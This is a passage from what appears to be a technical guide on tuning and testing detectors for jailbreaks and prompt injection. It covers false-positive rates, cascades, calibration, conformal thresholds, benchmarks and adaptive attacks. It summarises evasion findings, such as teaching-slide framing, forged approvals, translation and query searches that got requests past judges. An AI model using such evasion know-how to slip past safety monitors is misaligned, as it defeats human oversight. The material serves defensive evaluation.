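Real traffic also contains attacks, which tend to have the highest scores. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the target false-alarm rate is 0.1%, attacks alone could fill the top 0.1% of an unlabelled sample, and the threshold would be too high to catch most of them. Someone has to read the highest-scoring prompts and remove the attacks. Removing prompts just because they score high would set the threshold too low, because some of them are the false alarms the sample is meant to count.

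### When attacks are rare

Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 attacks and the detector catches 90% of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 900 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts, so about 8% of its flags are correct. At 0.1%, there are only 999 false alarms, and about 47% of the flags are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of prompts that are attacks, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. The table gives this share for T = 90%.

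| Attacks per million prompts | F = 1% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of one injection detector's flags would be correct if one in 10 inputs were injections, but only 7.0% if one in 1,000 were. According to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), the kind of benign input affects the share of correct flags as much as the rarity of attacks does. One detector in that study had an AUROC of 0.879 but still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

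The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a prompt is flagged. If a reviewer needs two minutes per prompt, the 9,990 false alarms above take 333 hours to review and the 999 take 33. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that more false alarms may be justified when a flag leads to calling a customer back before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases.

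A strict limit on false positives can greatly reduce the share of attacks a detector catches. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's PromptGuard, which caught 22.82% of injections and flagged 2.91% of benign inputs at its default threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.999, the false positive rate was still 1.80%. Lowering it to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which PromptGuard caught 12.81% of injections. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, no detector that read a model's internal states averaged more than 41.6% detection at a 1% false positive limit.

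A small change in the threshold can also determine whether a detector catches a whole type of attack. For one family of attacks, MTK's detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Before settling on a threshold, it is worth plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for nearby values, separately for each type of attack.

Some developers choose the threshold that maximises a single metric instead of fixing a false-positive rate. *AlignTree* (2025) uses the F-beta score, a weighted combination of the share of flags that are correct and the share of attacks caught. The share of correct flags depends on how common attacks are in the tuning data, so a threshold tuned on a balanced set will usually be too low for traffic with few attacks.

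### How much benign data is needed

If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 benign prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 300 prompts therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a false alarm, and more if any occur.

| False alarms seen | Prompts needed to rule out rates above 1% | Prompts needed to rule out rates above 0.1% |
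|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

An operator should plan for more prompts than the first row lists. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 prompts. The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent, and 3,000 prompts from 50 users provide less evidence than 3,000 from different people.

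Published results often rest on smaller samples. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% for a two-stage guard for Chinese legal and compliance questions, based on a live test of 130 queries. Even if all 130 had been benign, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%.

Choosing the threshold and checking it both require data. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% limit on false positives, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. With a 0.1% limit, the single highest score determines it, so one unusual prompt could set it far too high. The check needs a fresh sample because the threshold was chosen to meet the limit on the original prompts.

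### Two cut-offs and a middle band

A detector can have two thresholds, blocking prompts that score above the upper one and sending those that score between the two to a warning, a human review or a second classifier. SRD-GUARD works this way, with thresholds of 3.0 and 6.0. The upper threshold limits wrongful blocks and the lower one limits the extra work, so each needs its own tolerable false-positive rate. If 0.05% of benign prompts score above the upper threshold and 1% score above the lower one, a million benign prompts lead to 500 wrongful blocks and 9,500 needless reviews.

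The review band can catch attacks that lower a score below the blocking threshold but not below the review threshold. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested Jev, a classifier from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each question its user defines in advance. They used the company's recommended thresholds of 0.35 for review and 0.70 for blocking. When they added one sentence that made harmful requests look like preparation for a teaching slide, the decision weakened on 19 of the 79 requests Jev had flagged. Seven passed, but the other 12 only dropped from "block" to "review", so a person would still have seen them.

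Sending prompts within a band of scores to a slower model helps little if the band is badly placed. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, does this for prompts that a fast classifier scores between 0.3 and 0.7. On a set of jailbreaks, the combination caught 94.4% of attacks and flagged 14.8% of benign prompts. The fast classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.2, caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. Using the slower model on about a third of the prompts thus avoided only three false alarms among 210 benign prompts.

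This is probably because the combined system also used 0.2 as its cut-off outside the band. A prompt scoring 0.25 was flagged outright, while a riskier one scoring 0.5 was checked by the slower model. The paper's figures imply that about 20 of the 31 false alarms came from scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Starting the band at 0.2 would have sent those prompts to the slower model too.

The width of the band also has to suit the scores. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on each side sends scores from 0.10 to 0.20 to the next stage, but a margin of 0.15 sends everything from 0 to 0.30, which can include most of the benign traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead sets the width by the share of prompts that fall in the band, and varies that share to control how often a model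 that needs more compute runs.

### Setting the stages of a cascade

In a cascade where the first stage forwards only suspicious prompts, the second stage can't catch an attack that the first doesn't forward. If the first stage forwards 90% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 81%. The first threshold should therefore be set using known attacks, for example at the score that 99% of them exceed, as long as the operator can process the benign prompts that also exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of their recorded attacks. The second threshold then has to keep the whole cascade's false-positive rate within its limit.

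*Escalate or Close* (2026) tested cascades on malicious requests to websites and shows how many attacks a weak first stage can miss. Each first stage forwarded the 20% of traffic it scored as riskiest to Jev, whose threshold was set so that about 5% of benign requests passed both stages. On path traversal, an attack that tries to reach files outside a website's public folders, Jev alone caught 99%. Behind a small language model it caught 79%, and behind a simple model of character sequences only 19%. Neither first stage had been trained on this kind of attack.

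Hand-written rules made a better first stage, and with them the cascade caught 97% of the same attacks. But it caught 73% of recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It caught just 29% of attempts to bypass a login, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, the same as ordinary traffic, and no threshold can separate requests that have the same score.

The average cost per prompt is

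c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of prompts that the first stage forwards. In *Escalate or Close*, Jev costs $25.59 per million requests. With e = 20%, its share of the bill falls to $5.12 per million, plus the cost of running the rules. For a service with ten million requests a day, that is about $19,000 a year instead of $93,000. The saving of roughly $75,000 costs 25 percentage points of detection on recent exploits.

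A cascade saves no time if its first stage is too slow. In Chen's system, the first stage runs on an ordinary processor and takes 38.91 milliseconds on average, while the second runs on a specialised chip and takes 21.77. Only 5.4% of queries reached the second stage in the live test, so the formula gives an average of 38.91 + 0.054 × 21.77 = 40.1 milliseconds per query. Chen measured 41.63, nearly twice as long as sending every query straight to the second stage.

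### Calibrated probabilities

A score is calibrated if it matches how often prompts with that score are harmful, so that 70% of the prompts scored 0.7 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models are generally miscalibrated. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the guard's logits by a number T fitted on labelled examples. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

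Calibration changes a classifier's scores but not their order, so it does not make a single classifier better at separating attacks from benign prompts. It matters more if the detector averages scores from several classifiers, since an overconfident one would otherwise dominate the mean.

Calibrated probabilities also depend on how common attacks are. Suppose that in a test set that is half attacks, 70% of the prompts scoring 0.7 are attacks. The odds that such a prompt is an attack are then 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. If only one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 2.33 to 999, a probability of 0.23%. A cut-off of 0.7 chosen to mean "probably harmful" would not have that meaning in real traffic where attacks are this rare.

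Calibration also does not carry over reliably from one task to another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but too high on diagnostic cases, though it tested only 52 of these cases. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities for single yes/no questions tended to be slightly too low. For jailbreaks in a set of real chats, however, the best threshold was 0.85, and using it instead of the default of 0.5 raised the F1 score from 0.717 to 0.833.

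### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods turn the benign quantile into a guarantee. For a new prompt x and n benign examples, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calculate

p(x) = (1 + number of benign examples that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1),

and flag x if p(x) is at most α. With 2,000 examples and a 1% limit, the system flags a prompt if no more than 19 of them score as high. The guarantee holds because a new benign prompt is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so its chance of landing in the top 1% is at most 1%.

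This requires the new benign prompts to be exchangeable with the examples, meaning that they all come from the same mix and their order makes no difference. Moving from curated prompts to those of real users breaks that assumption, and a new group of customers can break it too. When Bista and colleagues took their examples from one collection of legitimate emails and tested on another, a classifier set to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails flagged 2.1%. An attacker who got malicious prompts into the benign examples could also raise the threshold.

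Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over possible samples, so the false-positive rate for a particular threshold can exceed the limit. With 100 examples, the false-positive rate in their tests averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000, the standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points, and they recommend using at least that many. A 0.1% limit requires at least 999 examples, because p(x) can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

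The conformal threshold helped most with language models that wrote their probabilities as text. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values when it rated emails for phishing. An ordinary threshold tuned for 1% false positives produced 4.0%, and temperature scaling made no difference because it moved all 11 values together. The conformal threshold reduced false positives to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, detection fell to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use. Averaging three randomised runs gave GPT-4o a finer scale and raised its detection rate to 73.2%.

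Tied scores can also make a plain quantile threshold flag too many inputs. Li and colleagues set a threshold for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 at the 99th percentile of its scores on clean inputs, but it flagged 4% to 5% of those inputs because many had exactly that score. An operator who finds such a tie should move the threshold to the next higher score and measure how many more attacks the detector misses.

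Bista and colleagues also use p(x) to choose among several actions. Emails with p(x) above 0.10 pass, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist, and the system blocks the rest. The guarantee limits the share of legitimate emails that receive each action or a stricter one. For a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, it would allow up to 4,950 legitimate emails a day to be reviewed or blocked, so the 0.10 threshold deserves as much thought as the one for blocking.

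### Separate groups and replaced parts

The overall false-positive rate can be acceptable even when the rate for some users is too high. If 95% of prompts are in English with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 5% are in Russian with a rate of 10%, the overall rate is just under 1%. A separate threshold for Russian would fix this, but it needs its own benign sample, again about 3,000 prompts to rule out rates above 0.1%. The same applies to uses that produce unusual text, such as programming. Separate thresholds also let attackers write in whichever language has the weakest detection, so the operator should measure true-positive rates for each group as well.

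A threshold stops being valid when any part of the pipeline changes. Suppose a detector flags a prompt when its highest-scoring rewrite reaches 6.0, and 1% of benign prompts are flagged. A new rewriting model then uses blunter language, which adds 0.5 to every rewrite's score, so the detector now flags every prompt that used to score at least 5.5. If 4% of benign prompts used to score that high, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4%.

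Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. MTK scores prompts by comparing them with a set of reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only that set for one protected model, MTK detected anywhere from none to all of the same attack prompts, depending on the draw. An operator therefore has to measure both rates again after any replacement of the reference set.

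The supplier of a hosted classifier may update it. Li and colleagues tested Jev 1.13.0, while *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested version 1.14 and found it the best calibrated of the judges it compared for grading responses. That result doesn't show that cut-offs chosen for 1.13.0 would flag the same share of prompts with 1.14. Operators can keep using one version until they have tested the next.

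### How published settings were chosen

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, includes two detectors based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. One divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, this threshold is the average result for a collection of jailbreaks. The detector catches 31.19% of those jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of other prompts.

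A threshold set at the average attack score isn't based on a tolerable false-positive rate. A few very high scores, up to 1,380.55, also pull the average far above the median jailbreak score of 47.32. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, these rates would mean about 240 flags for every correct one, though NVIDIA found some wrongly labelled examples and many prompts resembling system instructions among the false positives. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering but warns of many more false positives on code and on languages other than English.

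The other NVIDIA check looks for strings of odd characters at the start or end of a prompt, and flags a perplexity above 1,845.65. That threshold is the second-lowest value among 50 prompts made with the automated attack GCG, so the reported detection of 49 out of 50 follows from the choice of threshold rather than from a test on separate attacks. The false-positive rate of 0.04% is more informative, and makes this check much better suited to blocking.

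NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* copies both numbers into an example chatbot and presents the filter as an alternative that takes less compute than having a language model check every prompt. The chatbot refuses every prompt the filter flags, so each false positive blocks a legitimate request. A 7.44% false-positive rate might be acceptable if the filter instead forwarded flagged prompts to a better classifier.

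Jev's cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.70 are round numbers, one half the other, which suggests they were not set from quantiles of benign scores. Li and colleagues copied them from TypeSafe's guide and mention no data supporting them. The guide applies the same pair to four questions, about jailbreaks, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, any of which can trigger a review. A fifth question rates severity, and a rating of 2 or more turns a review into a block.

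With these settings, Jev flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests and 27 of 100 benign ones. Five language models using the same cut-offs flagged 9% to 17% of the benign requests. The benign requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so Jev's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower, but the test did not measure this. An operator could keep TypeSafe's questions and use their own benign traffic to choose a new cut-off for each, then check how many prompts are flagged by at least one question.

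## Testing against benchmark and red-team attacks

Test results depend heavily on which attacks and benign prompts the testers choose. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a set of open-source detectors for prompt injection, one of which looks for abrupt changes in writing style. That detector had an F1 score of 1 on a synthetic test set from the same project, but 0 on 50 newly generated business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections.

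### Designing the test

The best protection against such surprises is to hold out whole families of attacks. A family is all the prompts made with one technique, such as role-play or Base64. If testers split a collection of attacks at random, the test set will contain near copies of the training attacks, and the detector only has to recognise a familiar technique. To hold out a family properly, the developers must also ignore it when they choose the transformations, the rewriter's instructions and the number of versions. A system with a Base64 decoder will do well on Base64 prompts, but that is little evidence of how it will handle an encoding its developers didn't think of. The underlying requests should be new too, because a guard that has learned a request about forged passports may recognise it however it is worded or encoded.

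Detection rates should also be measured separately for each family of attacks. A baseline of hand-written patterns from Munirathinam's project caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in three public benchmarks. In all three, it caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections. The overall rates probably differ mostly because the benchmarks contain these attacks in different proportions.

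Testing a detector requires two sets of benign prompts. Ordinary prompts, ideally from the operator's own traffic, show how many users will have legitimate requests flagged. Sensitive-looking prompts show whether the detector reacts to alarming words or to the request itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, call these prompts "pseudo-malicious" and give the example of a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. They report that on one Llama model, their detector, MTK, caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of sensitive-looking ones. However, its thresholds did not carry over from curated prompts to those of real users. Pooling the two benign sets would give a false-positive rate that depends mainly on their relative sizes.

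Detectors should be compared at the same false-positive rate. Suppose a detector that scores six versions of each prompt catches 85% of attacks and flags 3% of benign prompts, while the guard alone catches 70% and flags 1%. For a fair comparison, the guard's threshold must be lowered until it also flags 3% of benign prompts. If it then catches 84% of attacks, the five extra versions raise the detection rate by one percentage point.

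Every rate needs a confidence interval. For instance, five false alarms among 100 benign prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

Testers should also check that every prompt was actually transformed as intended. When Li and colleagues first tested their judges on Chinese translations of harmful requests, the translating model had silently refused 43% of them. The attack appeared to get 8% of blocked requests past Jev and 23% to 38% past the language-model judges. The gap between Jev and the language-model judges disappeared once every request had a real translation.

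### What the public benchmarks measure

Five benchmarks appear often in this field. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure false alarms. OR-Bench mainly tests for false alarms, while JailbreakBench and WildGuardTest contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

| Benchmark | Contents | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 openly harmful requests | Detection of undisguised harm, or of attacks built from these requests | Many near-duplicates and years of reuse |
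| HarmBench (2024) | Harmful requests, standard attack methods and a classifier that judges responses | Whether an attack gets a harmful response | Older attacks and a judge based on Llama 2 |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on similar topics | Jailbreak success, or a guard's ability to tell similar requests apart | Small size and some requests taken from older benchmarks |
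| WildGuardTest (2024) | Human-labelled prompts and responses, both direct and adversarial | Harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals | A companion training set that resembles the test |
| OR-Bench (2024) | Benign prompts that look harmful, written by language models | Over-refusal | Labels from language models and use in tuning |

AdvBench is the benchmark most compromised by reuse. Zhang and colleagues list it as a source of the known harmful requests that MTK uses as reference points, and they also built all their test attacks from it, so MTK may have compared test prompts with the requests hidden inside them. A high score on AdvBench's plain requests is even weaker evidence, since a guard may have seen them in training.

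A guard trained on WildGuardTrain is also likely to score better on the companion test set, WildGuardTest, than on an operator's traffic. Even if the test prompts are new, they come from the same sources as the training prompts and follow the same labelling policy.

A benchmark can also lose its value as a test when developers use it to choose a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the researchers chose thresholds that limited the increase in the false-positive rate on OR-Bench to 5 percentage points. That is a reasonable use of OR-Bench, but a low false-positive rate on it afterwards shows only that the tuning worked.

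Stored attacks can become outdated, because an attack that worked on one model may fail on another. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) applied jailbreak techniques to 50 harmful requests. A Llama 3 model answered all of the disguised requests, while a Falcon3 model answered none. Testers should therefore run stored attacks against the model they want to protect and report a separate detection rate for those that still work.

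Public test sets are also easy to optimise for, even by accident. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. One check is to write new requests in a benchmark's categories, keep them private and compare the guard's detection rates on the new and public requests. If the rate is much lower on the new requests, the guard has probably learned the public ones.

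### Three baselines

The most basic test compares the full method with the same classifier scoring only the original prompt. At equal false-positive rates, the difference in detection rate shows the combined effect of the transformations and extra scorings. SRD-GUARD's test without rewriting is an example.

A detector that scores six versions of a prompt gets six chances to flag it, which can raise detection even if the transformations do nothing useful. To account for this, testers can score the unchanged prompt six times and apply the same aggregation rule. For example, if a judge's answers vary and it flags a certain harmful prompt 30% of the time, the chance that it flags the prompt at least once in six tries is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. For a borderline benign prompt that it flags 10% of the time, the chance rises to 47%. Only an improvement beyond this baseline is evidence that changing the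 text helped. If the classifier always gives the same text the same score, this baseline is the same as scoring the original prompt once.

The remaining baseline is a different kind of detector that needs less computation. Comparing against it shows whether the extra computation is worthwhile. One candidate is single-pass detection (SPD), which Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. They observed that a model's probabilities for the first tokens of its response are more spread out for an attack than for an ordinary prompt. SPD takes the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the response and calculates the negative logarithm of each one's probability. A small classifier trained on attacks and benign prompts then uses these 250 numbers to label the prompt.

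Candogan and colleagues compared SPD with SmoothLLM, which needs ten responses to edited copies of the prompt. The table shows results for the version of SmoothLLM that swaps characters. The benign prompts are general instructions from the AlpacaEval set.

| | SmoothLLM, Llama 2 | SPD, Llama 2 | SmoothLLM, Vicuna | SPD, Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG attacks caught | 99.75% | 99.75% | 99.67% | 99% |
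| AutoDAN attacks caught | 92.67% | 100% | 32.25% | 95.75% |
| PAIR attacks caught | not tested | not tested | 16.67% | 79.33% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 57.75% | 0.25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Time per prompt | 19.71 s | 0.23 s | 23.07 s | 0.36 s |

On Vicuna, SPD and SmoothLLM both flagged 12.5% of these benign prompts, so their detection rates can be compared at the same false-positive rate. SPD caught far more of the AutoDAN and PAIR attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports that SPD caught 96.25% of GCG attacks and SmoothLLM caught 11%, but SPD also flagged 16.5% of the benign prompts, compared with only 0.75% for SmoothLLM. The GPT-4o-mini results therefore don't show how the methods would compare at the same false-positive rate.

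SPD also had an advantage over SmoothLLM, which requires no training, because it had trained on other examples of the same attack families. It would lose this advantage against an unfamiliar attack. A fair test would hold out each family from SPD's training as well.

TokenSAR, the score used by Rubenbauer and colleagues, needs no training on attacks. It measures how uncertain the model was about the first ten tokens of its response and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning:

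TokenSAR = Σ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. To find the weight wᵢ, the method deletes the token and measures how much the meaning of its sentence changes, then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 1.18, and most of it comes from the last token.

With one Llama 3 model, TokenSAR flagged every adversarial prompt that the model had answered. But the threshold was the 75th percentile of benign prompts' scores, so the detector flags about a quarter of benign prompts by design.

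A higher TokenSAR threshold might work much better on some models. For Llama 3.1, the threshold was 0.24, while three-quarters of the adversarial prompts scored above 1.00. On Vicuna, which has weaker safety training, adversarial prompts did not score higher than benign ones, and the detector caught only a third of the adversarial prompts. TokenSAR is therefore a useful baseline only for models that have learned to refuse, and only after the operator raises the threshold.

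Both methods need the probabilities of the response's tokens, but some hosted models return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. Candogan and colleagues adapted SPD to use the top five tokens at each of 25 positions. This version flagged about 10% of benign prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Repeating a clean input

If a safety judge's decisions vary randomly, a harmless edit can look like a successful attack. Li and colleagues measured this variation in their October 2026 comparison of eight judges. They sent 200 unaltered moderation requests and 200 unaltered emails to the judges twice more and counted how often the resulting action, such as "pass" or "block", differed from the original one.

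Six of the eight systems could answer the moderation questions. The table gives their results on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, with 95% intervals for the benign results.

| Judge | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Actions changed on repetition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | 79% | 27% (19–36%) | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% (9–22%) | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% (10–25%) | 5.5% |
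| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% (6–19%) | 5.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% (4–15%) | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% (6–19%) | 8.6% |

On the phishing-detection emails, the language-model judges changed 1.5% to 5.2% of their actions and Jev changed none. Jev's internal severity rating changed in 75% of the repeated moderation requests but rarely crossed the limit that would change the action. Testers should therefore compare final decisions as well as raw scores.

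If a judge changes 8% of its decisions when given the same requests again, an attack that gets 5% of blocked requests past it may be no more than noise. The 8% includes changes in both directions and covers benign requests, so a closer comparison would be the share of blocked harmful requests that pass when resent unchanged. For a detector with a rewriter, the repetition must include the rewriting, since the rewriter may produce different text each time.

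Jev flagged the most benign requests. Its interval overlaps those of most other judges, but the differences aren't necessarily due to chance. All six judges received the same requests, so testers can compare any two using only the requests on which they disagreed. Jev flagged 12 more benign requests than GPT-6 Astra. If Jev flagged all 15 that Astra flagged plus 12 others, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The evidence of a real difference would be much weaker if each judge flagged many requests that the other passed.

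The ranking of judges also changed with the task, so a moderation benchmark is a poor guide to how a judge will handle email. When the attackers added a sentence presenting a phishing email as a training example, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing it had previously caught, and its detection rate fell from 52% to about 20%. With the same sentence added, Jev still caught every email it had flagged before, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged more injections. Jev resisted every forged approval in the moderation test, but forged approvals got 19% to 29% of its previously flagged phishing emails through.

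### Testing more than one wording

Most benchmarks give each request in a single wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested how much the wording affects whether models respond harmfully. They took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and put each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent all five forms to five chat models and had another model judge whether the responses were harmful.

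No form was consistently the most dangerous. Different requests succeeded in different forms, so a much larger share succeeded in at least one form than in the original.

| Model | Original wording | Most successful single form | At least one of five forms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
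| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Zhou and colleagues tested whether having five tries alone explained this by sending the original wording five times to two of the models, with response randomness set to its minimum. None of the 370 previously safe requests became unsafe, so repeating the same prompt would not have revealed the problem.

Benign prompts were also sensitive to wording. Between 6% and 18% of 250 benign requests were answered in their original form but refused in at least one other. A test that uses only one wording per prompt can therefore miss both harmful responses and unnecessary refusals.

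The experiment tested chat models that are now old, not separate detectors. Some rewrites also changed the request, and the judge found that only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the original intent. Still, the tests with paraphrased responses showed that a detector's decision also depends on wording, so testers should use several wordings of both harmful and benign prompts. Of the requests that succeeded in at least one of the five forms, a single form revealed 53% on average, and three forms revealed 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of forms.

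Testers should not generate the test wordings with the detector's own rewriter, which may easily undo changes it would have made itself. They should report how often a single wording gets through on average, and also the share of requests for which at least one wording does, because an attacker needs only one. When calculating confidence intervals, they should group all wordings of the same request, since five wordings of one request provide less information than five different requests.

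### Attacks designed for the detector

Fixed attack sets overstate robustness because their creators did not know the detector they would face. A real attacker can try something else after a failure. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Tests of defences against prompt injection have often left out adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a particular defence. In May 2025, Jia, Shao and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, criticised studies that measured success with a single injected instruction or a few existing attacks. They retested several defences with more varied tasks and with adaptive attacks. PromptGuard and Attention Tracker, which detects shifts in the model's attention towards an injected instruction,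 failed against some existing attacks and most adaptive ones. Some detectors had high AUROC but still made many errors at the threshold they used.

In a June 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts, then tested it on 500 benign prompts and 500 attacks designed to evade it. HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in a model's internal activations, caught almost none of the attacks. On Llama 2, 81% of the attacks got the model to comply, and the researchers estimate that 78% did so without being detected. On Vicuna, both figures were 90%.

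They calculate the share of attacks that both succeed and escape as

attack success rate × (1 − true-positive rate).

Multiplying the attack success rate by the detector's miss rate gives the exact share of attacks that work and escape detection only if the detector catches successful and failed attacks at the same rate. Suppose 80 of 100 attacks work and the detector catches 50 of the 100. The formula gives 40 that work and escape, but the true number could be anything from 30 to 50. Counting these attacks directly avoids the problem.

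On Vicuna, MTK caught 85% of the attacks designed to evade it. However, Zhang and colleagues designed both the detector and the attack, and an outside team might find a stronger attack. Their attackers also had full access to the model and the detector, which is more than most attackers have. Because of this access, and because these detectors read internal activations instead of scoring altered prompts, the failure rates don't transfer directly to a detector built on transformations.

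In general, attackers who adapt to a defence get past most published defences, according to two studies that Munirathinam summarises.

An adaptive test should give skilled testers the detector's design and let them revise their attacks after each result. The report should state the testers' access, the number of queries and the hours they spent, because "no successful attack" means little without these details. Hiding the detector's scores may not help much. In a small automated search by Li and colleagues, limited to eight queries per request, attacks got past Jev for 5 of 50 requests when the search had access to its probabilities and 4 of 50 when it had access only to the final action. Attacks got past GPT-6 Astra for 11 and 14 of 50 requests, respectively. The search also ran about eight times faster against Jev than against GPT-6 Astra because Jev is faster, so an operator with a fast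 detector has more reason to limit repeated attempts.

### Are transformed versions separate layers?

Supporters of layered defences reply that an attacker who can beat each check separately may still struggle to beat all of them at once. Munirathinam tested this with only 20 attacks, all aimed at the writing-style detector. That detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20. Without a classifier that judges meaning, the others caught 14. Because the attacks targeted only one layer, the test doesn't show how well the full set would withstand attacks on every layer.

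By the same argument, scoring many versions of a prompt helps most when the versions miss different attacks, because under a maximum rule an attack must get a low score in every version to escape detection. If three versions each miss 20% of attacks, the detector misses 0.8% if their errors are independent and 20% if they all miss the same attacks. Testers can measure where a detector falls between these extremes by counting the attacks that every version misses. A result of 15% would mean that the three versions together catch 85% of attacks, compared with 80% for one version alone.

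Zhou and colleagues' results suggest substantial overlap in which requests succeeded across the five forms. If the forms had succeeded independently at their measured rates, 26% to 58% of requests would have succeeded in at least one form, depending on the model. The actual range was 12% to 28%. Their figures also imply that each successful request worked in 1.8 to 3.4 of the five forms on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 if the successes had been independent. Some of this overlap may come from the tools, because three of the four new forms relied on the same translation system. A detector that makes all its versions with one rewriter has the same weakness.

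These failures occurred in chat models, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. But a single guard is also likely to repeat its errors across versions of a prompt, except where a step such as decoding makes a hidden request readable. Until a test shows otherwise, an operator should count versions scored by the same guard as one layer of defense with some added coverage.

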